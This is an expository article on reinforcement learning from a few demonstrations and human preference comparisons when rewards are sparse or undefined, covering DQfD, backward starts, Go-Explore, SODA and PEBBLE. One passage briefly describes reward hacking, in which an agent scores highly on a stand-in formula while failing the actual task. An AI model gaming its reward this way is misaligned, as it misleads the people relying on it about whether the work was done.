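# Reinforcement learning from a few demonstrations and human feedback when rewards are sparse or undefined

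## What makes a reward sparse or undefined, and what a person can supply instead

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. It has produced very strong players of Go and many video games, where the rules or the score supply the reward. In many other tasks, the reward is either sparse, meaning that an agent acting at random almost never receives it, or undefined, meaning that nobody can write a rule that scores the behaviour they want. In either case, a person can help by showing the agent how to do the task or by judging what it does. Because people's time is expensive, much of the research is about how little of this help is enough.

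### A corridor of twenty rooms

For example, an agent might have to cross a corridor of 20 rooms. Each room has four doors, one of which leads onward while the other three end the attempt. The agent starts every attempt in room 1. It earns a reward of 1 for leaving room 20 by the correct door and 0 for everything else.

At each step the agent receives an observation (here the number of the room) and takes an action (it picks a door). The rule by which it chooses is its policy. One whole attempt is a trajectory, and a short stretch of one is a clip. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

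$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, an attempt that gets through the corridor has a return of $0.99^{19}$, or about 0.83, and every other attempt has a return of 0.

The Q-value of an action in a given state is the agent's expected return if it takes that action and then follows its policy. Under the best policy, the right door in room 20 has a Q-value of 1, the right door in room 19 has 0.99, and so on back to 0.83 in room 1, while wrong doors have 0. An agent that knew these values would only have to pick the door with the highest one in each room. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates them from experience. After each step, it moves the estimate for the chosen action towards the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the highest Q-value in the next state.

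Learners of this kind usually keep their past steps in a replay buffer and draw training batches from it, so one lucky success can be used in many updates. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used a buffer that held the game-playing agent's most recent million steps. Q-learning is also "off-policy", meaning that it can learn from steps that another policy chose, so a recording of a person can go into the same buffer.

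### Too rare to find, or impossible to write down

An agent that picks doors at random gets through the corridor with probability $(1/4)^{20}$, or about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. At one attempt a minute, a physical robot would need about two million years, and it would learn nothing in the meantime. Theorists call this kind of task a combination lock, and *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) points out that every Q-value stays at zero until the first complete success. The usual exploration method, $\epsilon$-greedy, takes the best-known action most of the time and a random one otherwise, but until that first success no action is known to be better than the others.

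A sparse reward is defined but is zero almost everywhere. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) explains that the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of exact actions the agent needs before its first reward. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a room full of hazards and fetch a key before scoring, and random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. Small misleading rewards can make learning even harder. *PC-PG* (2020) describes a lock in which each correct move incurs a small penalty and a dead end incurs none, so an agent that follows its early rewards learns to reach a dead end quickly.

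The trillion figure applies to blind search. An agent that remembered which doors had failed in which rooms would get out of the corridor after at most 60 failures. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes methods that explore in this deliberate way, with losses that grow only polynomially in the number of states, the number of actions and the length of the task. The corridor has only 20 states, but an agent that sees a game screen or a camera image faces far more than it could ever visit, so it cannot explore them one by one.

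People choose sparse rewards mostly because they are easy to state and hard to get wrong. For example, a reward can depend only on whether a robot has moved an object to its target. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) adds that policies learned from such rewards tend to do what people wanted, whereas more elaborate rewards can leave the agent stuck in a local optimum.

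A reward is undefined when nobody can write a formula or program that scores the wanted behaviour. If every door in the corridor led onward, exploration would be trivial, since every attempt would reach the end. But if the agent also had to avoid disturbing the people who work in the rooms, nobody could write a formula, computed from its sensors, that tells a considerate walk from an annoying one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A simple stand-in formula often leads to reward hacking, in which the agent scores highly on the formula but fails at the task. Open-ended tasks, such as building something attractive in the video game Minecraft, are even harder to score because they have many acceptable outcomes and no fixed path, so a person has to judge the result.

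A sparse reward is an exploration problem, while an undefined reward is a specification problem. Faster computers eventually help with exploration, but not with specification, because extra attempts don't help if nobody can score them. A task can have both problems if people can recognise success only when they see it and the agent never gets close to it.

### What a demonstration supplies

A demonstration is the sequence of observations and actions recorded while an expert does the task. For the original corridor, it consists of 20 pairs of room and door. Identifying the one working sequence among $4^{20}$ takes 40 bits of information, and one demonstration contains all 40.

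A demonstration contains good actions and good states, and the states matter just as much when the reward is sparse. Suppose the 20 recorded steps go into the replay buffer. The last step raises the Q-value of the right door in room 20 to 1. Later updates pass 0.99 back to room 19 and continue back to the start, so the agent avoids the two million years of exploration.

Behavioural cloning, the simplest use of demonstrations, needs no reward. It trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the expert's action from each observation. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes how a small drone learned this way to fly down a forest trail. The training images came from cameras that a hiker wore, and the hiker's walking direction was the action to copy.

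A clone has seen only the states that the expert visited. One mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, where it is more likely to make another. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show how these errors compound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the expert's states, its chance of making a mistake somewhere in $T$ steps is about $T\epsilon$. Each mistake can spoil all the remaining steps, so the expected number of bad steps can reach $T^2\epsilon$. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, that is 10 bad steps per attempt, against 0.1 if each error affected only one step.

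In their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner is retrained with these answers added to the data. The loss then grows as $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When recovery is easy, $u$ is a small constant and the loss grows linearly in $T$. In the corridor, no expert could recover from a wrong door, so DAgger's guarantee is no better than plain cloning's. DAgger also needs an expert to be available throughout training. Interventions, in which a person takes control of the agent during training to correct it, yield similar data.

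For years the quadratic formula was the standard argument against cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it is too pessimistic in many cases. They train the clone with the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's action, and they assume that the expert's policy is among the candidates. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, and a policy that uses the same parameters at every step, the clone's shortfall in return is at most of the order of

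$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the range of the total reward, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies and $n$ the number of demonstrations. The length of the task has dropped out. If every step can earn a reward then $R$ itself grows with length, but the shortfall grows linearly and not quadratically. In their experiments, on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, longer tasks made the clones no worse. The experts there were trained agents, however. For an expert whose choices vary at random, as a person's do, the same work proves that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when every step earns reward.

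A cloned policy can match a discrete choice such as "door three" exactly, but it can match a robot's motor command only approximately. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct systems in which disturbances die out if left alone, yet the error of any smooth, deterministic copy grows exponentially with the length of the task, whichever algorithm produced it. In the proof, the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which of two systems it is controlling, and the corrections that steady one destabilise the other. In their simulation, sending no commands eventually gave smaller errors than every learned policy.

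The learner can avoid this problem by committing to several actions at a time (action chunking) or sampling its actions from a richer generative model, or the expert can provide demonstrations that cover more states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) covers chunking and wider data collection. If the system itself is unstable, some tasks can't be learned by any method that only watches demonstrations. These are worst cases, and the simulated walker of Foster and colleagues, which also has continuous actions, showed no such blow-up in error, so these results don't show that cloning fails on robots in general. But a low copying error on the expert's own recordings doesn't guarantee that the learner will perform well.

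A learner can also try to infer the expert's goal. Inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward function under which the demonstrations look close to optimal, then trains an agent on that reward. Because the agent practises in the environment, it experiences the results of its own mistakes and largely avoids compounding error. The weakness is that many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. If the right door in every room happens to be blue, a reward for opening blue doors fits as well as a reward for reaching the exit. Either reward multiplied by a hundred also fits, as does a reward of zero everywhere, since it makes all behaviour equally good. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists constant and rescaled rewards among the sources of this ambiguity, which Ng and Russell had called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*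 (2000). More data of the same sort does not resolve it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the problem persists even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. A demonstration in a second corridor with differently painted doors would help distinguish the reward for reaching the exit from the reward for opening blue doors.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which differences between rewards matter for which purposes. For example, the best policy stays the same if we add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is zero at the end of the attempt. When the added terms are discounted and summed over a trajectory,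 they cancel in pairs and leave only $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which the agent's actions can't change. But confusing exits with blue paint causes harm as soon as the agent enters a building with a different colour scheme.

An agent that only imitates also cannot do much better than the person it imitates, as Ibarz and colleagues point out. And someone has to be able to demonstrate the task, which is hard when it involves controlling, for example, a robot with many joints and a shape nothing like a human's.

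### What a comparison supplies

People can judge many tasks that they cannot perform. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a sports coach, who could not match the athlete's performance but whose feedback still improves it. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, a person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie, or says the two cannot be compared. The team chose comparisons over numerical scores because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons.

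A set of such answers is not yet a reward. To get one, the method fits a reward model, a neural network $\hat r$ that predicts how good each moment of behaviour is. The link between rewards and answers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the total predicted reward of the two clips. The probability that the person prefers clip 1 is then

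$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

so the odds of preferring a clip grow exponentially with its lead in total reward. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with a difference in points standing for a chance of winning. Training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss over all the answers collected:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \ln P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln P(2 \succ 1)\big]$$

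Here $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0 if the person chose clip 1, the values are swapped if they chose clip 2, and both are 0.5 for a tie.

If the model predicts total rewards of 3 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2, it gives clip 1 a probability of $e^3/(e^3 + e^1) \approx 20.1/(20.1 + 2.7)$, or about 0.88, of being preferred. If the person prefers clip 1, the loss is $-\ln 0.88$, about 0.13, and training changes little. If the person prefers clip 2, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the two totals strongly towards each other. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, so 103 and 101 would give the same result, and a learned reward therefore has no fixed zero.

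People also misclick, so Christiano and colleagues assume that one answer in ten is random, which keeps a single absurd label from dominating the fit. The agent then trains by ordinary reinforcement learning on $\hat r$, which scores every step, including the great majority that no person watches.

The drawback is that each answer carries little information. A choice between two clips provides at most one bit, or about 0.7 of a bit if a tenth of answers are random. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person provides a few hundred bits per hour. An answer also shows which clip is better but not by how much. A clip worth 10 loses to one worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100, and the model can learn the difference only through comparisons with clips whose values fall in between.

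A more serious problem can arise at the start of training, when all the agent's behaviour is bad in the same way and comparisons can't identify anything better. If one attempt in the corridor ends in room 1 and another in room 3, a person can prefer the second, and that preference serves as an intermediate reward. But if wrong doors led into rooms that looked just like the right ones, every clip would show the same aimless wandering, and the person could only call ties. A few ties are useful because they train the model to give two clips equal rewards, but if every comparison is a tie, the model can't learn which behaviour deserves a higher reward.

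Some theory supports collecting demonstrations before comparisons. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) treats demonstrations as a coarse, high-level guide to what a person wants and comparisons as a way to settle particular details. It proves that, for a robot that picks its questions to gain the most information, starting with demonstrations is at least as informative as any other order. But a comparison can sometimes be more informative than a demonstration. In the simplified model of *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), a fallible demonstrator who faces many mediocre options will often pick one of them, which can't happen when a comparison offers only two extremes. When just one feature of the reward is in doubt, comparisons are more informative in this model. With many features in doubt, a comparison may well test an irrelevant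 one, and which method is more informative can depend on how reliably the person chooses.

### Few of what?

Researchers in this field often measure a method's input in demonstrations, comparisons, human hours or environment steps (the actions the agent takes while it trains). Sample efficiency means performance per unit of input, so a method can look very efficient in one unit and very inefficient in another.

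The same number of demonstrations can represent different amounts of play. Ibarz and colleagues used five demonstrations for each of two Atari games, which at 15 steps a second came to about 12 minutes for Private Eye and 84 for Q\*bert. Comparisons take a more consistent amount of time. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues typically took three to five seconds for each one. Ibarz and colleagues estimate 750 an hour, so their largest batch of 6,800 labels would take about nine hours. But no fixed number of comparisons is equivalent to a demonstration. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024), four demonstrations brought a language model closer to one person's writing than 500 comparisons by that person did.

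Environment steps are easy to overlook because they take little time or money in a simulator. The same Atari agents trained for 50 million steps, which is about 39 days of continuous play at 15 steps a second. On a physical arm, that much training would rule the method out, however few demonstrations it needed. Christiano and colleagues calculated that a day's training for their own Atari runs cost about 25 US dollars in rented computing, while the five hours a person takes to label 5,000 pairs cost about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage.

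## Atari games with rare rewards, learned from one or a few demonstrations

The player earns the first points in Montezuma's Revenge by reaching a key, which requires climbing down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jumping over a skull, and climbing up a third ladder. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) trained a strong Q-learning agent on the game for 200 million steps, and it averaged 0.1 points. A similar agent that also had five recordings of a person playing got past the point where exploration fails and averaged about 4,700. The person scored at least 32,300 in every recording, about seven times the agent's average.

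### Keeping demonstrations in the replay buffer

DQfD (deep Q-learning from demonstrations) builds on the deep Q-network, a neural network that takes the last four game screens, shrunk and converted to grey, and estimates a Q-value for each of 18 joystick actions. The agent holds its chosen action for four frames, so it makes 15 decisions a second. The five recordings total 17,949 steps, or about 20 minutes of play at that rate.

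In the corridor, putting a recording into the replay buffer was enough because every untried door had a value of 0. A neural network starts with arbitrary values. If it gives an untried action a value of 5, Q-learning copies that 5 backwards along the recording, because it always uses the highest value in the next state. The recordings don't correct this mistake because they show only what the expert did.

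DQfD deals with this through a large-margin loss, which pushes the value of every other action below that of the expert's action $a_E$:

$$J_E = \max_a \big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

The margin $\ell$ is 0 for the expert's own action and 0.8 for all others. Suppose that the expert jumped, and that the network's values are 2.5 for jumping, 2.2 for going right and 2.0 for going left. The loss is then

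$$\max(2.5,\ 2.2+0.8,\ 2.0+0.8) - 2.5 = 3.0 - 2.5 = 0.5$$

Jumping already has the highest value, but it leads by only 0.3, which is 0.5 short of the 0.8 margin, so the loss is 0.5. Training raises the value of jumping and lowers that of going right until the gap reaches 0.8. If the expert had gone left instead, the loss would be $3.3 - 2.0 = 1.3$.

Training has two phases. In the first, the network trains on 750,000 batches of demonstration steps before the agent starts playing. It minimises the margin loss together with the ordinary Q-learning loss, a ten-step version of the Q-learning loss, and a penalty on large network weights. The ten-step version adds up the next ten recorded rewards and uses an estimate only for the rewards after them, so a reward affects the estimated values of earlier states sooner.

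In the second phase, the agent plays, and its own steps fill the rest of the buffer. When the buffer is full, new steps overwrite the agent's oldest ones but never the demonstrations. The margin loss still applies to the demonstrations but not to the agent's own steps, because there is no reason to copy those.

Steps that the network predicts badly are also sampled more often. A step's priority is the size of its last prediction error plus a small constant, and its chance of selection is proportional to that priority raised to the power 0.4. The constant is 0.001 for the agent's steps and 1 for demonstrations, so a demonstration step is about 16 times as likely to be selected as an agent step when the network predicts both perfectly. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent sampled demonstrations more often as training went on. Hester and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations become more useful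 as the agent reaches new screens.

Without the margin loss, the agent started much lower and improved more slowly. Removing the ten-step loss lowered its starting performance almost as much. Two older methods that only add demonstrations to the buffer did clearly worse than the full method, even with the same prioritised buffer and ten-step loss. Researchers working with physical robot arms also keep demonstrations in the buffer.

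DQfD outscored the same kind of agent trained without demonstrations on 41 of 42 Atari games during the first million steps, and the other agent took 83 million steps on average to catch up. But in the published scores from each agent's best stretch of training, the agent without demonstrations scored higher in 22 of the 42 games, though often only slightly. Most of these games give frequent rewards, and in those the demonstrations mainly saved training time. The lasting gains came in games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent without demonstrations found almost no rewards.

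Even in those games, reinforcement learning didn't always add much to the demonstrations. Plain cloning scored 576 on Montezuma's Revenge, far below DQfD, but on Private Eye it did slightly better than DQfD (43,048 against 42,457). On Pitfall, which has very rare rewards and frequent penalties, cloning scored 183 and DQfD 57, both far below the demonstrator's worst game (3,662).

### Starting next to the reward

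A recorded demonstration can also supply starting points for practice. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen start the agent near the end of the recording and let it learn the rest of the game by ordinary reinforcement learning, training only on the score and not on the demonstrator's actions. Once the agent does well from there, they move the start a little further back, repeating this until it plays from the beginning.

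In the corridor, the agent would start in room 20, where it needs four attempts on average to find the exit by picking doors at random. Once it has learned that door, it starts in room 19 and again needs about four attempts to find the right door, because it has already learned the way out from room 20. Working back to room 1 this way takes about 80 attempts, compared with 1.1 trillion for blind search from room 1.

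A failed attempt costs one step, since a wrong door ends it. A successful one has to go all the way to the exit, which takes 1 step from room 20, 2 from room 19, and 20 from room 1. The 20 successes therefore take $1 + 2 + \dots + 20 = 210$ steps and the 60 failures take 60, or 270 steps altogether. For $N$ rooms the total is

$$\frac{N(N+1)}{2} + 3N$$

which grows with the square of $N$, while blind search grows as $4^N$. This assumes that a single success is enough to learn a door, and a neural network needs many. But Salimans and Chen found the same quadratic growth when they ran a standard learning algorithm on a similar task with two actions per state.

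The method requires a simulator that can return to any state in the recording. An Atari emulator can save and restore its full state instantly, but nobody can do that with a physical robot and the objects around it.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent first started one jump away from the key. Later it started halfway up the ladder, then before the skull, then on the rope. The start moved back whenever at least 20% of attempts matched or beat the demonstrator's score from the same point. A schedule fixed in advance did not work well on a game this difficult.

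Salimans and Chen, who were novices at the game, recorded the demonstration with a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes. The recording was about 15 minutes long and scored 71,500. The trained agent scored 74,500. It collected more diamonds than they had and used a key that reappears after a while, which they hadn't known about.

The method needed only one demonstration but about 50 billion frames of play, or about 26 years at 60 frames a second. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so the two researchers could not repeat it to check how reliable the result was. The method failed on Gravitar and Pitfall, where they could not find settings that got the agent through the whole demonstration.

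The score of 74,500 also depends on Atari games being deterministic, which lets an agent score well by learning one long sequence of actions. A common test for this is "sticky actions", in which the emulator repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent chooses. Under this test, the agent's average score fell to 10,000.

### Letting the program find its own demonstration

Backward starts need a recording of success, but a program can produce it instead of a person. *Go-Explore* (2019) introduced a program that does this by search, and *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) developed it further. The program keeps an archive of situations it has reached, each with the best sequence of actions that led there. It picks one, favoring those it has seen least, and restores the emulator to that point. Then it plays 100 mostly random steps and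 adds anything new to the archive. To keep the archive small, it shrinks each screen heavily and treats screens that then look alike as one "cell".

In the corridor, returning the agent to rooms it has already reached saves nearly as many tries as backward starts, and nobody has to know the way. Once the agent reaches room 2 by chance, the program can return it there, and the agent needs about four more tries to reach room 3. A program that always returned the agent to the furthest room it had reached would need about 80 tries to reach the exit. A real game branches in many directions, so the search takes much longer.

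For Montezuma's Revenge, each search ran for 2 billion frames. Ecoffet and colleagues then trained an agent on the best recordings from ten searches, using a modified version of backward starts. This training ran for another 10 billion frames, with sticky actions. The agent scored 43,791 on average, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. Searching and training took about 30 billion frames in total, not much less than Salimans and Chen used with their human recording.

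People can still help the search by describing the game. When the team defined a cell by level, room, position and the keys held, the score rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. *TopoExplore* (2026) uses much the same description for this game and adds a door detector, for which its developers set the colour by hand.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) removes the need for hand-made or shrunken cells. The method runs many copies of the game side by side. When a copy loses a life, it restarts from the state of the surviving copy with the highest score, and ties go to the copy on the least familiar screen. Familiarity is measured by a second neural network, whose prediction errors are large on screens that were rare in its training. After ten searches of 400 million frames each, and a much longer training phase with backward starts,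 the agents averaged 196,312 with sticky actions. The same approach averaged 101,972 on Pitfall, where Salimans and Chen had failed.

| Method on Montezuma's Revenge | Human demonstrations | Experience | Average score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning alone | 0 | 200 million steps | 0.1 | Hester and colleagues |
| Cloning alone | 5 | none | 576 | Hester and colleagues |
| DQfD | 5 | 200 million steps | 4,638 or 4,740 (two tables) | Hester and colleagues |
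| Backward starts | 1 | 50 billion frames | 74,500 (one agent); 10,000 with sticky actions | Salimans and Chen |
| Go-Explore, cells from the screen | 0 | about 30 billion frames | 43,791 with sticky actions | Ecoffet and colleagues |
| Go-Explore, cells described by people | 0 | about 20 billion frames | 1,731,645 with sticky actions | Ecoffet and colleagues |
| Search with many copies | 0 | 4 billion frames of search, then longer training | 196,312 with sticky actions | Mhammedi and Cohan |

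Human demonstrations are therefore no longer needed for a high score in a game that a program can save and restore. They remain much more valuable when restoring isn't possible. One alternative is to give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, but the bonus methods that Mhammedi and Cohan list for comparison score only between about 8,000 and 14,500. According to *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), most such methods never score on this game. A version of Go-Explore that learns to return to old states instead of restoring them reached 97,728, but it relied on cells described by people.

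### Turning a handful of successes into values

Basiri Azad and Boedecker (2025), in *Fill in the Blanks*, propose a simpler use of demonstrations that needs no restoring of states. They assume that the only reward is a 1 for completing the task. If a recording succeeds at step $T$, the return from an earlier step $t$ is just the discounted 1, so they assign it to the recorded action directly:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow \gamma^{T-t}$$

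In the simplest version, every other Q-value starts at 0. In the corridor, the right doors get at once the values that ordinary Q-learning would have to pass back from room to room. From then on, the agent learns from its own attempts by the usual rule, with a learning rate $\alpha$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

The recording needn't be optimal. If the player took ten unnecessary steps in the corridor, the value in room 1 would be $0.99^{29}$, or 0.75, instead of 0.83. That is too low but still far above 0, and the agent can correct it later.

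To estimate the benefit, Basiri Azad and Boedecker define regret as the chance of choosing a wrong action, averaged over all states. With all values at 0, an agent with four actions chooses at random and has a regret of 0.75. After one optimal demonstration, an $\epsilon$-greedy agent with $\epsilon = 0.1$ goes wrong in a demonstrated state only when it acts at random and picks one of the three wrong actions, which has a probability of $0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.075$. In their example, a grid of nine squares, the demonstration visits five. The regret is then

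$$\frac{5 \times 0.075 + 4 \times 0.75}{9} = 0.375$$

or half of what it was.

This average understates the value of a demonstration in a large environment, where the demonstration covers a tiny share of the states but an agent that follows it seldom sees the rest. In the corridor, the demonstration covers every room, so the agent picks the right door with a probability of 0.925 each time and gets through all 20 rooms in about 21% of its attempts. The pair therefore call their formula an upper bound on the regret in practice. That holds only if the agent stays near the demonstration, and an agent that strayed from it early could do worse.

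They checked this in FrozenLake, a maze with holes in the ice, using a single demonstration. Regret, weighted by the states the agent visited, was 0.59 in the easy maze, 0.26 in the medium one and 0.38 in the hard one, compared with about 0.75 in all three without a demonstration.

With a neural network, the assigned values can shrink towards 0 because nearly all of the agent's new steps have zero reward. The full method, SODA, therefore keeps demonstrations in a separate buffer and trains on one batch from each buffer at every update. The network also sorts values into fixed bins instead of predicting an unrestricted number, which limits large overestimates for unfamiliar actions. A low discount factor $\gamma$ can also make values far from the goal too small to distinguish from the random outputs of an untrained network. At 100 steps from the goal, the value is 0.37 with a $\gamma$ of 0.99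 but only 0.006 with a $\gamma$ of 0.95.

The neural-network tests used LunarLander, in which the agent lands a small spacecraft, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. With ten demonstrations, SODA learned both tasks from the sparse reward, while a standard algorithm without demonstrations failed. Simply drawing half of each batch from the demonstrations helped little, as Hester and colleagues also found in Atari. In tests with 1, 5, 10 and 50 demonstrations, one was enough to solve the task, and more made learning faster. Worse demonstrations, from an agent whose training had stopped early, slowed learning in HalfCheetah and slightly lowered the final result in LunarLander.

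These tasks are easier than Montezuma's Revenge, and each result comes from only three runs. The demonstrations came from agents trained with a much more detailed reward, so the tests don't show how well a person's recordings would work. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) reports a similar tolerance for poor data with another method. Its simulated four-legged robots did only slightly worse with fewer recordings and with gaps in them, and adding even a single recording with large gaps could work better than using the task reward alone.

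### When there is no reward to find

All of these methods need a reward that somebody has already defined. Backward starts compare the agent's score with the demonstrator's. Without a score, Go-Explore could fill its archive but could not choose which recording to learn from. In SODA, a person could mark the recordings as successes by hand, but the agent would still need a reward for its own attempts. Removing the reward leaves DQfD with little except its margin loss, which only teaches the agent to copy. To use DQfD without the game's score, Ibarz and colleagues had to train a reward model first and let the agent learn from the model's predictions.

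## Learning from comparisons alone, and how few labels suffice

A simulated one-legged robot can learn to do backflips without a hand-written reward or a demonstration. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues taught it by comparing 900 pairs of short clips, which took less than an hour. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) taught a similar robot to backflip with 50 comparisons. Researchers have since found several other ways to reduce the number of labels needed, but most of their evidence comes from experiments where programs stand in for people. Needing fewer labels also doesn't help if the agent never does anything worth preferring.

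### The method of 2017

Christiano and colleagues train the agent and the reward model together in a loop. The agent acts, a person compares clips of its behaviour, and the program refits the reward model. The agent then trains on the new predicted rewards, which changes its behaviour and produces new clips to compare.

In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons covered the behavior of an agent still acting at random. The program then requested comparisons less and less often, but the requests could not stop early. When all the comparisons for the Atari game Pong came from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and its rallies went on forever.

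The team tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. All of these have a known reward, which the team hid from the agent and used only to measure the results. They also blacked out the on-screen score. They stopped telling the agent when an attempt ended, because ending an attempt when the robot falls over would reveal that falling is bad.

With 700 human labels per task, the robots came close to what the same learning algorithm achieved with the true reward. The Atari games used 5,500 labels each, with mixed results. On Q\*bert, for example, the agent never learned to finish the first level from human labels, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. People spent fifteen minutes to five hours giving feedback according to the introduction, or thirty minutes to five hours according to the description of the experiments. They gave feedback on less than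 1% of the agent's experience.

The team also used a simulated labeller, a program that picks whichever clip has the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, a human label was between half as useful and just as useful as a simulated one. The exception was a four-legged robot, where human labels did clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. In Atari, training on human labels often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer simulated labels. Each human result comes from a single run.

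### Reusing old experience and asking better first questions

Christiano and colleagues used learning algorithms that discard experience soon after collecting it, because these work better with a reward model that keeps changing. The agent therefore needs a lot of new experience, and the person has to keep labelling while the agent collects it.

Lee and colleagues switched to soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions that learns from a replay buffer. The rewards stored in the buffer go out of date as the reward model changes. If the model gives a step 0.2 when the agent takes it, but would give it 0.9 after another hundred labels, the agent would go on learning from the 0.2. To prevent this, PEBBLE recalculates the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes, which takes some computation but no human time.

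PEBBLE also prepares the agent before anyone answers a question. An untrained robot only twitches, and a person can't say much about two clips of twitching. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent ignores the task and looks for unfamiliar states. Its reward for reaching a state $s$ is

$$r = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest state in the buffer. For example, suppose that a state is a single number, that the buffer holds 1, 2, 3 and 10, and that $k$ is 1. The state 10 is 7 away from its nearest neighbour and earns $\ln 7$, or about 1.95. The state 2 is 1 away and earns 0.

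With 1,400 simulated labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on three walking and running tasks. The team's reimplementation of the 2017 method, even with up to 2,100 labels, fell short of its own underlying algorithm trained on the true reward. On a four-legged walker, recalculating the old rewards improved PEBBLE's performance greatly, and the exploratory start improved it further.

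PEBBLE needed many more labels for Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does tasks such as opening a drawer. Its budgets ranged from 2,500 to 50,000 simulated labels, depending on the task. At Ibarz and colleagues' estimate of 750 labels an hour, a person would need about 67 hours to provide 50,000.

### Training the reward model in advance

Much of what a reward model learns about closing a door also applies to closing a window. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, therefore train the reward model on other tasks first. They use a method called MAML, which looks for starting weights that adapt quickly:

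$$\min_\psi \sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L(\psi, D_i),\ D_i\big)$$

Here $\psi$ stands for the weights of the reward model, $D_i$ for the comparisons from earlier task $i$, $L$ for the loss on those comparisons and $\alpha$ for the step size. $\psi - \alpha \nabla L(\psi, D_i)$ gives the weights after one training step on task $i$. The starting weights $\psi$ need not predict every task well, as long as one training step on a task is enough to make them do so. On a new task, the program returns to these starting weights whenever new labels arrive and adapts them to all the labels collected so far.

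The pair tested this on six Meta-World tasks with a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest label budgets. They used 200 simulated labels for closing a window or a door, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for Sweep Into, the hardest task. On every task except pressing a button, the agent finished as good as SAC trained with the true reward. They also moved policies from a simulator to a physical arm. In a reaching task, the arm stopped about 6 cm from the target on average, against 10 to 13 cm with PEBBLE.

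These small budgets exclude the labels used for pretraining. The pair pretrained the Meta-World reward model on 250 variations of ten tasks, with 6,000 simulated comparisons for each variation, or 1.5 million in total. Of the 52 episodes behind each variation, 50 came from scripted policies that could already do that task or another one. The method saves a great deal of human time if somebody has already solved related tasks, but it does not really learn from comparisons alone.

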